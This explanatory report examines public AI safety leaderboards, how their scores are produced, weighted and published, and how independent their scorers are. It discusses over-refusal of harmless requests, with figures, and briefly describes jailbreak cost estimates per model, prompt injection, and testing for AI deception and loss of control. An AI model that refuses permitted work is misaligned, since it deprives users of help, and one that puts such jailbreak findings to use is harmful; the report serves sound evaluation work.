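# Public AI safety leaderboards: who publishes the scores, how independent the scorer is, and how a score can be checked

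## What a public AI safety leaderboard is and how a score gets onto it

A public AI safety leaderboard is a table, open to anyone, that ranks artificial intelligence (AI) models or the companies that make them by one or more safety scores, and is updated as new models come out. The models are mostly large language models, systems like ChatGPT and Claude that answer a written request, or "prompt". Many of the scores measure how often a model refuses requests for dangerous help. Corporate buyers, journalists and officials read the rankings, often without looking at the tests behind them. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, launched such a leaderboard on 1 December 2026. According to the company's *Toward a safer future* (2026), the leaderboard should help "users and decision-makers" pick a suitable model.

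Every leaderboard ranks models by their results on one or more safety benchmarks. A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts plus a rule for scoring the answers. XSTest, for instance, has 450 prompts. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* describes them as a mix of harmless requests that sound dangerous and unsafe requests that resemble them. The harness is the software, with its settings, that sends the prompts to a model and collects the answers. A judge model is a second AI model that classifies each answer as safe or unsafe. Some benchmark makers also keep private test items, which they never release because a developer could train its model on them.

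The developer is the company or group that made the model. The scorer runs the tests and turns the answers into scores, and the publisher decides which scores appear on the leaderboard and in what form. Publishers include companies, nonprofits, universities and an industry consortium, and they often do the scoring themselves. A developer can also score its own model. It usually reports these first-party scores in a system card, a document published around the time of release that describes the model's abilities, risks and test results. Public leaderboards are meant to fill the gap that first-party scores leave. Gray Swan (2026), a security company that launched a rival tracker on the same day Artificial Analysis launched its own, argues that the leading laboratories test extensively but keep much of the data private. Gray Swan has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells evaluations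 to those laboratories.

### Tests of models and grades for companies

The term "safety ranking" is used for both behaviour leaderboards and company indexes. A behaviour leaderboard reports what models did when a scorer tested them. A company index grades developers on what they disclose, how they govern themselves, and what they promise to do if a model turns out to be dangerous.

The best-known company index is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The institute's staff selected the indicators and companies and collected evidence, and a panel of experts gave the grades. The index uses the American school scale, on which an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0. In the summer 2026 edition, Anthropic came first with 2.66, ahead of OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, and none of the nine companies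 got above a C+. As eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out, these grades do not certify how safely any individual model performs. A company with an excellent safety policy could still release a model that helps with most of what it should refuse.

Behaviour leaderboards also differ in what they count as safety. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, runs a Risk Index that averages six tests on a scale from 0 to 100, with lower scores safer. The center's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* says the tests cover answers to sensitive virology questions, resistance to attempts to break a model's safeguards, overconfidence on hard academic questions, false statements under pressure, and deceptive or harmful conduct in text-based games. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best average in late 2025, at 33.6. A model that refuses every dangerous request could still score badly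 on this index because it is overconfident, a fault that would not affect its score on a leaderboard that counts only refusals.

### The steps from a test to a rank

Turning a set of prompts into a rank takes roughly seven steps, and at each step someone makes a choice that a reader cannot work out from the final number.

The publisher first chooses which models to test and which settings to use. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) ran five benchmarks on 24 models they considered "prominent" for *HELM Safety*, an early leaderboard from Stanford University. The choice of settings attracts less notice. For example, many models have an optional reasoning mode, in which the model works through intermediate steps before it answers, and the scorer has to decide whether to turn it on. The developer also has some influence, since it decides which versions and settings outsiders can access.

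The publisher next needs prompts and a definition of harm. It can choose an existing benchmark, whose writers have already set both, or write a new one. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers, wrote its own harm definitions for a leaderboard that it retired in January 2025. Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness* explains that the company favoured no developer's view of safety and ranked models only by how many of 1,000 prompts drew an answer in its "high harm" category, ignoring lesser violations.

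The choice between public and private prompts may also affect a score. Scale AI's later benchmark, FORTRESS, has more than 1,000 adversarial prompts on national security and public safety, about half of them public. *FORTRESS* (2025), the paper that introduced it, gives the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 an average risk score of 78.05 out of 100. Scale AI's leaderboard, which also uses private prompts, gives 74.39 for what appears to be the same model. The difference is small, but anyone who quotes a FORTRESS score has to say whether it comes from the paper or the leaderboard.

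In the third step, the scorer collects the answers, and the score can depend on the harness. HarmBench is a public benchmark of 400 items that tests whether models refuse harmful requests. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*, the original evaluation wraps each request in 16 methods of attack and grades the replies with a purpose-built classifier (a program that sorts text into categories), whereas the Stanford leaderboard puts each request to the model directly and uses a different classifier. Two leaderboards can therefore report HarmBench scores that are not comparable. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), Cisco's researchers found that single-message and multi-message tests ranked 15 models differently, and that switching on one model's reasoning mode cut its failure rate by more than 40 percentage points.

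In the fourth step, the scorer judges the replies using people, a judge model or a list of phrases typical of refusals. Versions of OR-Bench, a benchmark of over-refusal (refusing harmless requests), use different methods. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* describes a version that detects refusals by matching phrases, while the version in *OR Bench*, from the Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI), has the model Llama 3.3 70B decide whether each reply is an acceptance or a refusal. The two methods might classify a reply differently if it opens with an apology and then complies. Judge models also make errors, and changing the judge may change the verdicts.

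Scale AI's procedure is more elaborate. For each harmful FORTRESS prompt, experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether an answer gives usable help to a wrongdoer. According to Scale AI's *Fortress*, three judge models answer these questions, and the majority decides each one. The share of "yes" verdicts is the answer's harm score, and the average harm score across all prompts is the model's risk score. The judges were OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all three also appear in the ranking.

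The fifth step is to decide whether to combine the results and, if so, whether to use a plain or weighted average. Scale AI keeps its risk and over-refusal scores separate and ranks models by risk alone. The publisher normally makes this decision, and it can determine which model ranks first, as a calculation below shows.

A leaderboard's publisher has to decide how to rank models whose scores differ only slightly. In an older FORTRESS table, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (risk score 12.96) and o3 (16.01) shared first place, presumably because their margins of error overlapped. In the newer, longer table, they rank joint third and joint eighth with the same scores, after other models were added. MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the AILuminate benchmark, grades chatbots relative to a reference group of accessible models. Its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* warns that a good grade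 means low risk compared with that group, within the tested scope, and does not mean that a system is free of risk. MLCommons also acknowledges substantial uncertainty from the choice of prompts, errors by the judge model and varying answers to the same prompt.

Last, the publisher puts the table online. It decides when to publish, which models to show first, whether to release the answers behind the scores, and when to revise or retire the table.

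### A worked case: the Artificial Analysis Safety Index

The Safety Index of 1 December 2026 went through all of these steps. Artificial Analysis combined five component evaluations. Four derive from public benchmarks and appear as FORTRESS-AA, CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA and OR-Bench-AA; the suffix apparently marks the company's own version of each. The company created the fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, to test whether a model's refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. Given what happened when others used HarmBench, readers should check that the procedures match before comparing a FORTRESS-AA score with one from Scale AI's table. The chart in the launch article shows 26 of 56 models.

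Artificial Analysis turned to industry for its definition of harm. It released the index alongside an Enterprise Model Risk Taxonomy, which classifies the ways a model can cause trouble for a business, and says it developed the taxonomy in partnership with NVIDIA and Microsoft. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* credits the taxonomy to those two firms and describes it as integrated into the index. Another 24 organisations lent support, including Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, MITRE, Scale AI and Gray Swan. Some of the 26 partners sell security products, and others, including NVIDIA, Microsoft, AI21 and NAVER, make AI models.

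The taxonomy has five areas: cybersecurity, data protection, content, human-AI interaction and bias. The first version of the index covers only part of it, concentrating on harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, which the partners had identified as those of most concern. The areas in scope include offensive cyber operations, self-harm, child safety, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Artificial Analysis deliberately left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where it depends on context. This is a defensible way to start, because it is hard to mark an answer wrong when reasonable people disagree about the right one. A high score therefore does not show whether a model treats applicants fairly or flatters its users.

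The most contestable choice is how Artificial Analysis accessed the models. It tested closed models, which stay on their makers' servers, through the makers' own online services. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numerical values it learned in training, and run the model. Artificial Analysis ran these models locally, without safety classifiers (separate filters that screen requests or answers). It says it chose this approach because the test should simulate how a motivated actor could engage with each model.

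There is a good case for this, because someone with bad intentions would not add filters that block his own requests. But it may mean that a closed model's score reflects its provider's safeguards as well as the model, while an open-weight model's score reflects the model alone. *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Help Net Security, 2026) summarises guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA, which says that closed models frequently come with guardrails from the provider and open-weight models often arrive as bare files. A bank that runs an open-weight model behind its own filters is therefore using a different system from the one scored, and quite possibly a safer one. Help Net Security also reports that anyone who holds the weights can alter or remove a model's safety behaviour, so a good score for an unmodified copy may overstate the protection against the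 motivated actor Artificial Analysis had in mind.

The headline table ranks open-weight models together with other models. Readers can partly separate them using the launch article, which has a chart for open-weight models alone and a section on whether refusals came from the service or from the model.

### Over-refusal and the weight it gets

If a score counts only refusals, a model that refused everything would come first, as Artificial Analysis points out, even though it would be useless. Benchmarks usually address this by adding harmless prompts, often on the same subjects as the harmful ones, and counting how many the model refuses. FORTRESS pairs its harmful prompts with harmless ones. For example, a request for a plan to repeat a crime might be paired with a request for a historical account of it.

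The two aims conflict in practice. In Scale AI's older table, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score, 12.96, but also the highest over-refusal score, 21.07, meaning it refused about one harmless prompt in five. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest risk score and the lowest over-refusal score, 0.49. The trade-off is not fixed, though, since OpenAI's o3 came close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet on risk with about a third of the over-refusal.

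Artificial Analysis folds both aims into one number. For each model it takes the refusal rate (the share of harmful requests that the model refuses) and the compliance rate (the share of harmless requests that it answers) and combines them in a "refusal-weighted mean", i.e. an average in which refusals count for more. The company justifies the extra weight by the gravity of the harms. If the mean is an ordinary weighted average, the formula is

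score = w × refusal rate + (1 − w) × compliance rate,

where w is the weight on refusals and lies above one half.

An invented example shows how much depends on w. Model A refuses 98% of harmful requests but answers only 70% of harmless ones. Model B refuses 90% of harmful requests and answers 95% of harmless ones.

| Weight on refusals (w) | Weight on harmless answers | Model A | Model B | First place |
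|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 84.0 | 92.5 | B |
| 70% | 30% | 89.6 | 91.5 | B |
| 80% | 20% | 92.4 | 91.0 | A |
| 90% | 10% | 95.2 | 90.5 | A |

The order flips at a weight of about 76%, so a publisher who chose 70% and one who chose 80% would name different winners from the same test results, though both could truthfully call their scores refusal-weighted. The type of average also matters. With w at 80%, a weighted harmonic mean, which pulls the result towards the lower of the two rates, gives Model A 90.7 and Model B 91.0, so B leads again.

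The same is true of real scores. If we subtract each of Scale AI's two figures from 100, so that higher is better, and take a weighted average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet beats o3 only if the risk score has more than about 82% of the weight. Scale AI does not compute such an average. It ranks models on risk alone, which is equivalent to giving the risk score 100% of the weight.

No test result can show which weight is correct. The right weight depends on how much worse it is to help one poisoner than to turn away one chemistry student, and on how often each of them asks. A hospital and a video-game studio might reasonably want different weights. The publisher of a single ranking has to pick one for everybody, and the developers near the top have an obvious stake in that choice.

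Model A's refusals and Model B's helpfulness were the same in every row of that table, and only the publisher's decision changed. Anyone relying on a rank therefore has to ask who published it and chose what to show, who ran the tests and judged the answers, and who else can check the results.

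## Who publishes safety scores and what the publisher decides

Developers, universities, nonprofits, industry consortia, security companies and government institutes publish safety scores. Each publisher has to decide which models to list, whether a developer can refuse, whether the developer sees its score before the public does, how to correct mistakes, and when to retire a test. Readers can easily overlook these decisions because the finished tables look much alike.

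### What developers report about themselves

A developer is in the best position to test its own model because it can start before release, switch safeguards on and off, and run tests that are too dangerous to hand to outsiders. But it also chooses which results to report. When Kaiyom and colleagues launched HELM Safety in 2024, they checked which models already had published results on their five benchmarks, from either the developer or the benchmark's makers. Only eight models in their table had a full, up-to-date result on any of the five. Anthropic's three Claude 3 models had three each, while OpenAI's GPT-4o had none. OpenAI may well have run other safety tests on GPT-4o, but a buyer could not have used published results to compare it with Claude 3 Opus on any of the five benchmarks.

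Developers had many safety tests to choose from. A survey that Kaiyom and colleagues cite counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018. Evaluations of the leading models had used only 12 of them by March 2024.

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks of all kinds. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the nearly 50,000 pairs of model and benchmark. Developers were the only source for 0.8% of pairs on safety benchmarks, compared with 12.5% on general benchmarks and 15.1% on agentic ones, which test how well a model carries out multi-step tasks with software tools.

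The 0.8% seems to conflict with the common complaint that most public data on model safety comes from developers' own testing, which is repeated in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, an article on Gray Swan's tracker. The two claims probably refer to different things. Reuel and colleagues took their results from leaderboards, the output of common testing software and volunteers, and they warn that the collection is not a census. A leaderboard that runs five benchmarks on 80 models adds 400 model-benchmark pairs to such a collection, while a developer's in-house test of whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon may add none. The figure is good evidence that outsiders supply most of the scores on shared safety benchmarks, but weak evidence of who does most of the safety testing.

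Developers also document their scores less fully than outsiders do. Reuel and colleagues examined 180 cases in which both a developer and an outsider had reported a score, and checked whether each had disclosed the basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as the limit on answer length. Outsiders disclosed 16.6% of these settings on average, and developers disclosed 0.0%. In 94 of 181 cases where several organisations had scored the same model on the same measure, the scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold. GPT-5's score on one mathematics benchmark ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%, depending on who reported it. Nearly always, only one party has published a score, so readers have no second score to compare it with.

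### Stanford's HELM Safety

HELM Safety addressed the gaps in developers' reporting by running all five benchmarks on every model and publishing the results. A university is well suited to this work because it has no model or security product to sell, and its researchers earn credit for publishing their methods in full. Industry still had some influence on what HELM Safety measured, because it drew its risk categories from an earlier taxonomy of developers' acceptable-use policies.

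Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard grew from 24 models to 81 by version 1.17.0, according to Stanford AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests*. The Future of Life Institute used scores from a sister leaderboard in its company index, as its *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) shows. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, has a section on HELM Safety.

Stanford AIMS lists three of HELM Safety's original five tests as saturated, which generally means that leading models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. The three are SimpleSafetyTests, HarmBench and the test described in Stanford AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team*, which was built from old conversations in which people tried to make a model misbehave. HELM replays the prompts from those conversations unchanged, so the test could not reflect newer methods of attack.

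All of HELM entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026. Under the *Maintenance Mode Policy* of Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which built HELM, volunteers keep the software and leaderboards available but add no new evaluations. Anyone can report an error publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and the volunteers will look at it when they have time. The table still has a model in first place, but it cannot include any model released since June. Academic leaderboards are prone to becoming outdated in this way because grants end and students graduate, while developers keep releasing models.

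### AILuminate and the companies behind it

An industry consortium can draw on its members for money and staff, which should make it easier to keep a leaderboard going. MLCommons had more than 125 members and affiliates in September 2025, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025). KMWorld's *MLCommons introduces AILuminate an important benchmark to measure the safety of LLMs* lists universities and companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA, in the working group that built AILuminate. The group assembled more than 24,000 prompts per language from several outside suppliers. MLCommons releases half of them for practice and keeps the other half secret for official tests. A drawback is that some companies that helped write the benchmark also make models it grades.

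MLCommons published the first grades in December 2024. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got "Very Good", as did two small open-weight models, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE. OpenAI's GPT-4o got "Good". Nobody outside MLCommons can repeat the official test to confirm these grades, because the prompts and judge models are secret.

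Developers had a say in which of their models MLCommons tested. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, the consortium picked the companies of greatest public interest for the first version, then worked with each to choose one cutting-edge model and one cheaper or more accessible one. It also offered its sponsors the option to appear in the public results. This probably made companies more willing to cooperate, but it also meant the first list was not a neutral sample of the market. In 2025 MLCommons announced a formal inclusion policy intended to cover as many of the models on the market as possible.

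A developer can keep its model out of the results, but MLCommons may then name it publicly. On its French-language results page, MLCommons grades only three systems and lists three others that qualified but were left out: a preview of xAI's Grok 3, Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS, and a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 adapted by NVIDIA, which also helped build the benchmark. Naming the missing models is sensible because it makes refusals visible. The page gives two possible reasons for an omission, that the company prohibits benchmarking or that it asked MLCommons to omit its results, but doesn't indicate which applies to which model. The reason matters because a company that asked for an omission may have seen a bad grade first, whereas a ban on all benchmarking prevents anyone from learning the score.

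MLCommons gives developers more protection while a test is in development. Its draft benchmark of resistance to jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards) covers only open-weight models, and MLCommons removes their names from the report. It would be unfair to embarrass a company with a test that might turn out to be faulty, but buyers learn that some models are weak under attack and not which ones.

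The consortium also controls how companies may advertise their grades. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* forbid anyone to publish a result from a practice test. A company that quotes an official grade must state the language, the benchmark version, the exact system and the date it looked up the result. It may compare the grade only with others from the same version and language. There is good reason for these rules, since the same model can have different grades. Gemma 2 9B was "Very Good" in the first results but is only "Good" on the French page.

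The ban on publishing practice results also means that the public never sees a developer's earlier attempts. In the online practice test, a developer can run its model on about half of the full prompt set, with the same secret judge models as the official test, and get what MLCommons calls "a very close approximation" of the official result. A company can therefore find out roughly what grade to expect, tune its model and try again. This is useful if the tuning makes the model safer, but it also lets the company put off the official test until it expects a good result. MLCommons' *AILuminate Global Assurance* (2026) describes a programme that will offer practice and official tests to developers as a service before release, so the companies that MLCommons grades will also be its clients.

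A company can dispute its official grade by emailing MLCommons. MLCommons will not show the company the prompts its model failed, because that would reveal the secret half of the test, so the company cannot point to a particular answer that the judges got wrong. If the official grade differs sharply from the practice grade, MLCommons offers to investigate with the company. MLCommons plans to replace prompts over time and note the changes in each new version, and each official score applies to one version.

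### Rankings from companies that sell security

Security companies can avoid some of this negotiation because they test models without asking the developers. In August 2025, the Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry association, introduced RiskRubric, a free leaderboard meant for companies whose engineers want to use dozens of models and whose security teams have to approve each one. The alliance built it with three AI security companies, Noma, Haize Labs and Harmonic Security. According to Harmonic Security's *Introducing RiskRubric* (2025), each model gets a report card on transparency, reliability, security, privacy, safety and reputation, based on public documents, data about the model and adversarial test results. The developer does not have to submit anything.

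These companies know a great deal about how attacks work in practice, and their customers give them a reason to keep a leaderboard current. But RiskRubric's report cards combine how a model behaves with what its developer discloses. A model with good documentation and a well-regarded maker can score well on transparency and reputation even if it refuses no dangerous requests. Readers who care about misuse will learn more from looking at the security and safety grades separately.

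The main weakness of scores published by security vendors is the vendors' commercial interest. Harmonic's announcement of RiskRubric ends with an advertisement for the company's own guardrails. CalypsoAI says that its testing product powers its leaderboards, which it presents as a way to find the safest model and test a system before deployment. A company that sells protection gains when models look unsafe, or at least uncertain enough to need checking, while a developer gains when its own model looks safe. This interest does not prove that any particular score is wrong, but an alarming result from a security vendor deserves the same scrutiny as a reassuring one from a developer.

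Scores on these leaderboards can also change a lot between updates. In one 2026 update of the index that CalypsoAI devised, described in F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, one model in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family fell from 91.03 to 73.31 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Nano fell from 91.49 to 74.73. The publisher had probably made the test harder, since so many models are unlikely to have become worse at once. Regular changes stop a test from going stale, as HELM's did, but they also make a score hard to interpret without its date. A company that required its suppliers' models to score at least 80 would have had to drop both models, even if their behavior had not changed.

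0DIN ranks 26 models using 1,697 attacks found by a community of outside security researchers. On average, the attacks succeed 7.2% of the time. Tests collected this way should be more realistic than prompts written in-house, but 0DIN still decides which submissions count, and it rejects 83% of them.

### FAR.AI and the problem of publishing weaknesses

When a nonprofit with no product to sell names weak models, readers have less reason to suspect its motives. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, named weak models on 29 July 2026, when it launched a leaderboard of how well developers protect their models against misuse. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes tests of four models under identical conditions, covering chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. The researchers looked for "universal jailbreaks", defined as attacks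 that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. They then estimated what it would cost an attacker with the researchers' tools to find one, and used that cost to measure robustness.

Finding an attack that worked in every domain cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5, and finding one for the cyber domain alone cost $24. Jailbreaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would probably cost more than $14,000.

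The gap between Grok 4.5 and the two strongest models is thus more than two hundredfold, with no known upper bound, because FAR.AI searched up to $14,000 without success. For the same reason, the results cannot rank Claude Fable 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI cautions that the dollar figures assume an attacker with its own tools and little expertise, and that a skilled attacker would find many more successful attacks. The three-quarters threshold also excludes some serious problems, such as an attack that works on 70% of requests.

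FAR.AI chose the models, built the tests and decided what counted as a failure. It also had to decide how much to reveal, because a public leaderboard shows attackers which models have weak safeguards. FAR.AI itself points out that someone refused by one model will probably try others. It says that it sent its full findings in confidence to all four developers before publication, so that they could correct errors and improve their defences, and that it removed operational detail from the public report. It withheld some attacks entirely. Its announcement does not mention a reply or a fix from xAI or Google, so readers cannot tell from it whether the jailbreaks still worked on launch day.

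Showing developers the results first is fair to them and can also help them fix faults. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell them. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which published the leaderboard five days before the article. If they are right, the better a publisher handles disclosure, the sooner its scores go out of date. FAR.AI has promised to update the leaderboard as new models are released, but those updates might not cover fixes to older models, so a company that fixed a fault within a week could keep a bad score for months.

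### Government institutes

Government institutes do not need to sell anything or win grants, and developers may trust them with information they would not give a private tester. The UK's AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) has tested both what models can do and how well their safeguards work. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out principles that others can apply in their own tests.

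Its weakness as a publisher is that it has disclosed too little. In 2024 the institute released results for five language models without naming them, and Kaiyom and colleagues criticised this kind of secrecy because it makes results harder for the public to interpret. The institute may have had little choice if developers gave it access on the condition that their models not be named. Still, a buyer cannot use a comparison of unnamed models, and a developer with a poor result faces no public pressure to improve it.

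The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has been more willing to name models. In September 2025 it published a comparison of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with American ones. Naming the models makes the results far more useful, but a national institute that compares foreign products with domestic ones also has an interest in the outcome, and readers abroad are likely to discount a result that favours the domestic products. As with a private publisher, the remedy is to release enough of the method for someone without that interest to repeat the test.

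### The publishers compared

The table below compares the publishers on the same questions. A dash means the answer is not clear from the publisher's announcement or policy described above.

| Publisher | Who picks the models? | Who owns the tests? | Can a developer refuse? | Does it see results first? | How are errors corrected? | When does a test end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, in a system card | The developer | The developer, or the makers of a public benchmark | Yes, by not publishing | Always | The developer decides | The developer decides |
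| HELM Safety (university) | Stanford | Various researchers; the tests are public | — | — | Public reports to volunteers | No new evaluations since 1 June 2026 |
| AILuminate (consortium) | MLCommons, at first together with the companies | MLCommons; half the prompts are secret | Yes, but MLCommons may list the model as absent | It can take a close practice test | By email, without sight of the failed prompts | Prompts change with new versions |
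| RiskRubric (security companies) | The partners; no submission needed | The partners | — | — | — | Continuous updates |
| FAR.AI (nonprofit) | FAR.AI | FAR.AI; some attacks are secret | — | Yes, in confidence | Developers can object before publication | FAR.AI revises the standard as attacks change |
| UK and US institutes | The institute | Varies | — | — | — | — |

Some leaderboards have different rules for including open and closed models. *New Leaderboards Rank Safety, More* describes four that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, set up with partners. Anyone could submit an open model for testing, but Hugging Face generally chose which closed models to include. On such a leaderboard, the host decides to leave out a closed model, while an open model may be missing only because nobody submitted it.

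No publisher in the table does well on every question. Secret prompts make it harder to train a model for the test, but they also make it harder to contest a grade. HELM's tests are public, so its grades are easier to contest but the tests are easier to train for. A right to see results first helps a developer correct errors, but it also gives the developer time to prepare a defence or ask for an omission. MLCommons' list of absentees seems the hardest rule to argue against, and RiskRubric and FAR.AI could adopt it without giving up any secrets.

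### Pass marks

Most leaderboards only rank models. A ranking always has a first and a last place, even if every model on it is safe enough or none is. A publisher can also set a pass mark, a fixed level that a model has to reach, so that all the models can pass or all can fail. A buyer can write a pass mark into a contract, and a regulator can write one into a rule. Requiring a rank, such as the top three, would work poorly because not every supplier's model could meet it.

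A publisher that sets a pass mark has to justify the level it chose, which is harder than justifying a ranking. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective or how they compare across models. The publisher therefore has to choose the level without an agreed method.

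FAR.AI tried to avoid this problem by publishing the Minimal Standard for Safeguards alongside its leaderboard. The standard lists attacks that a leading model should withstand. It is based entirely on defences that other developers already use, so no developer can complain that it is impossible to meet. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says that meeting the standard does not certify a model as secure, but that a model that fails it can be broken by techniques its competitors already stop. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard in public purchasing and use it to decide which models need closer testing.

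This is a reasonable way to set a minimum, but the minimum then depends on what the best developers happen to have done. If they had all neglected a kind of attack, the standard would not require anyone to defend against it. The required defences may also be too weak for the harm at stake, since a defence that is adequate for a model with modest knowledge of biology may be inadequate for a more capable successor.

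AILuminate's grades show how a scale can drift into being a pass mark. MLCommons compares the share of a system's answers that break its rules with the share for a reference model, which it builds from two of the safest small open-weight models. The boundaries are:

| Grade | Share of answers that break the rules |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times the reference |
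| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference |

Suppose the reference model breaks the rules in 4% of its answers. A system that breaks them in 5% has 1.25 times the reference rate and gets "Good". If a new version of the benchmark used a better reference model, at 3%, the same system, still at 5%, would have 1.67 times the reference rate and drop to "Fair". Such a scale works well for tracking a changing market but would work badly in a contract that required "Good" without naming the benchmark version.

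"Excellent" is the only grade with a fixed boundary. To earn it, a system can give at most 11 bad answers to the 12,000 prompts in each language's official test. If the judge models wrongly flagged one safe answer in a thousand, a system that gave only safe answers would get about 12 false violations and miss the grade roughly half the time, unless MLCommons corrected for the error. MLCommons says it tuned the judges mainly to avoid missing bad answers, which tends to produce more false alarms. Errors of this size hardly matter in the middle of a ranking, but they can determine whether a system near a pass mark passes.

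In its answers to common questions, MLCommons also describes "Good" as "a competitive level of safety" in one place and "the minimum acceptable level of safety" in another. GPT-4o's "Good" grade of December 2024 is respectable under the first description but a bare pass under the second. A purchasing manager who read only the second would reasonably treat "Fair" as a fail, although nothing in the calculation shows that a chatbot becomes unacceptable at 1.5 times the reference.

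People disagree about whether publishers should give verdicts at all. Peter Mattson, the founder of MLCommons, told AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) that he wanted grades a non-expert could understand and use. Reuel and colleagues give no grades and set no pass marks because, they argue, an adequate score depends on the country and the use. They also worry that developers would advertise a high mark for documentation as if it were a mark for safety. But the policy specialists they interviewed wanted clear conclusions rather than technical detail.

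Whether a publisher should set a pass mark depends on what a failure would show. If a model fails to stop an attack that its competitors already stop, the publisher can fairly call that a fail without knowing who will use the model. A single pass mark for an average over many kinds of harm is much harder to defend, because buyers weigh those harms differently.

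## What makes a scorer independent of the companies it scores

A scorer is independent of a developer if the developer can't influence its results or reward or punish it for them. Few scorers fully meet this standard, and people who call a scorer independent often mean only part of it. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked developers about outside testing, it defined an independent organisation as one with no financial or governance ties to the company. Under this definition, a tester with no such ties would count as independent even if the company chose what it could test and edited its report.

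A scorer's independence from the companies it scores depends on six things: who funds it, who owns it, who works for it, how it gets access to the models, who controls the tests and who controls publication. It is more useful to assess these separately, because a scorer can fail on any one of them while doing well on the other five.

### The parts of independence

The most familiar test of a scorer's independence is whether it takes money from the companies it scores. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers all its outside assessors payment, either directly or as credit for using its models, though some decline it. OpenAI never makes payment depend on the result, which removes a direct incentive to report favorable findings, but an assessor that hopes for another contract still has a reason to please its client. METR, a nonprofit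 that tests whether AI systems could escape human control, takes no payment for its risk assessments. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens (the units developers use to bill for model use), which it also uses for research and engineering. METR therefore still receives something of value from companies it assesses.

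Ownership matters because owners can replace a scorer's managers or sell the organisation. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, has announced that it is changing from a nonprofit into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose. The change creates shares that a developer or one of its investors could someday buy, although it does not itself tie Apollo to any developer.

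A scorer has personnel ties to a developer when members of the scorer's staff used to work there, hope to work there, own shares in the developer or sit on its board. These ties are hard to trace and can bias a score for or against the developer, since a former employee may be loyal to old colleagues or may have left in anger.

Scorers depend on developers for access mainly when they test closed models. Anyone can test a closed model through its public service after release, but only the developer can provide an early version, switch off the safeguards or show the model's full reasoning, and it decides how long a tester gets. The Future of Life Institute records that the UK's AI Security Institute got an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025, a week before Anthropic released it. Scorers don't depend on the developer in this way when they test open-weight models. METR labels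 its reports on DeepSeek's V3 and R1 "no company involvement", and most of its reports on closed models "partnership".

Access also affects whether the tests stay secret. A scorer that sends private test items to a developer's servers has shown them to the developer, unless the developer agrees not to keep them. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers could ask it to keep no data, but that this was not always technically possible for new models.

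Whoever controls a test can also decide that it was wrong. *Gray Swan*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, says that Gray Swan and Anthropic found and corrected grading errors in a benchmark of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model processes. Faulty tests should be corrected, but a developer will look hardest for the errors that hurt its own score, and rivals that don't work with the scorer may never get the chance to look for theirs.

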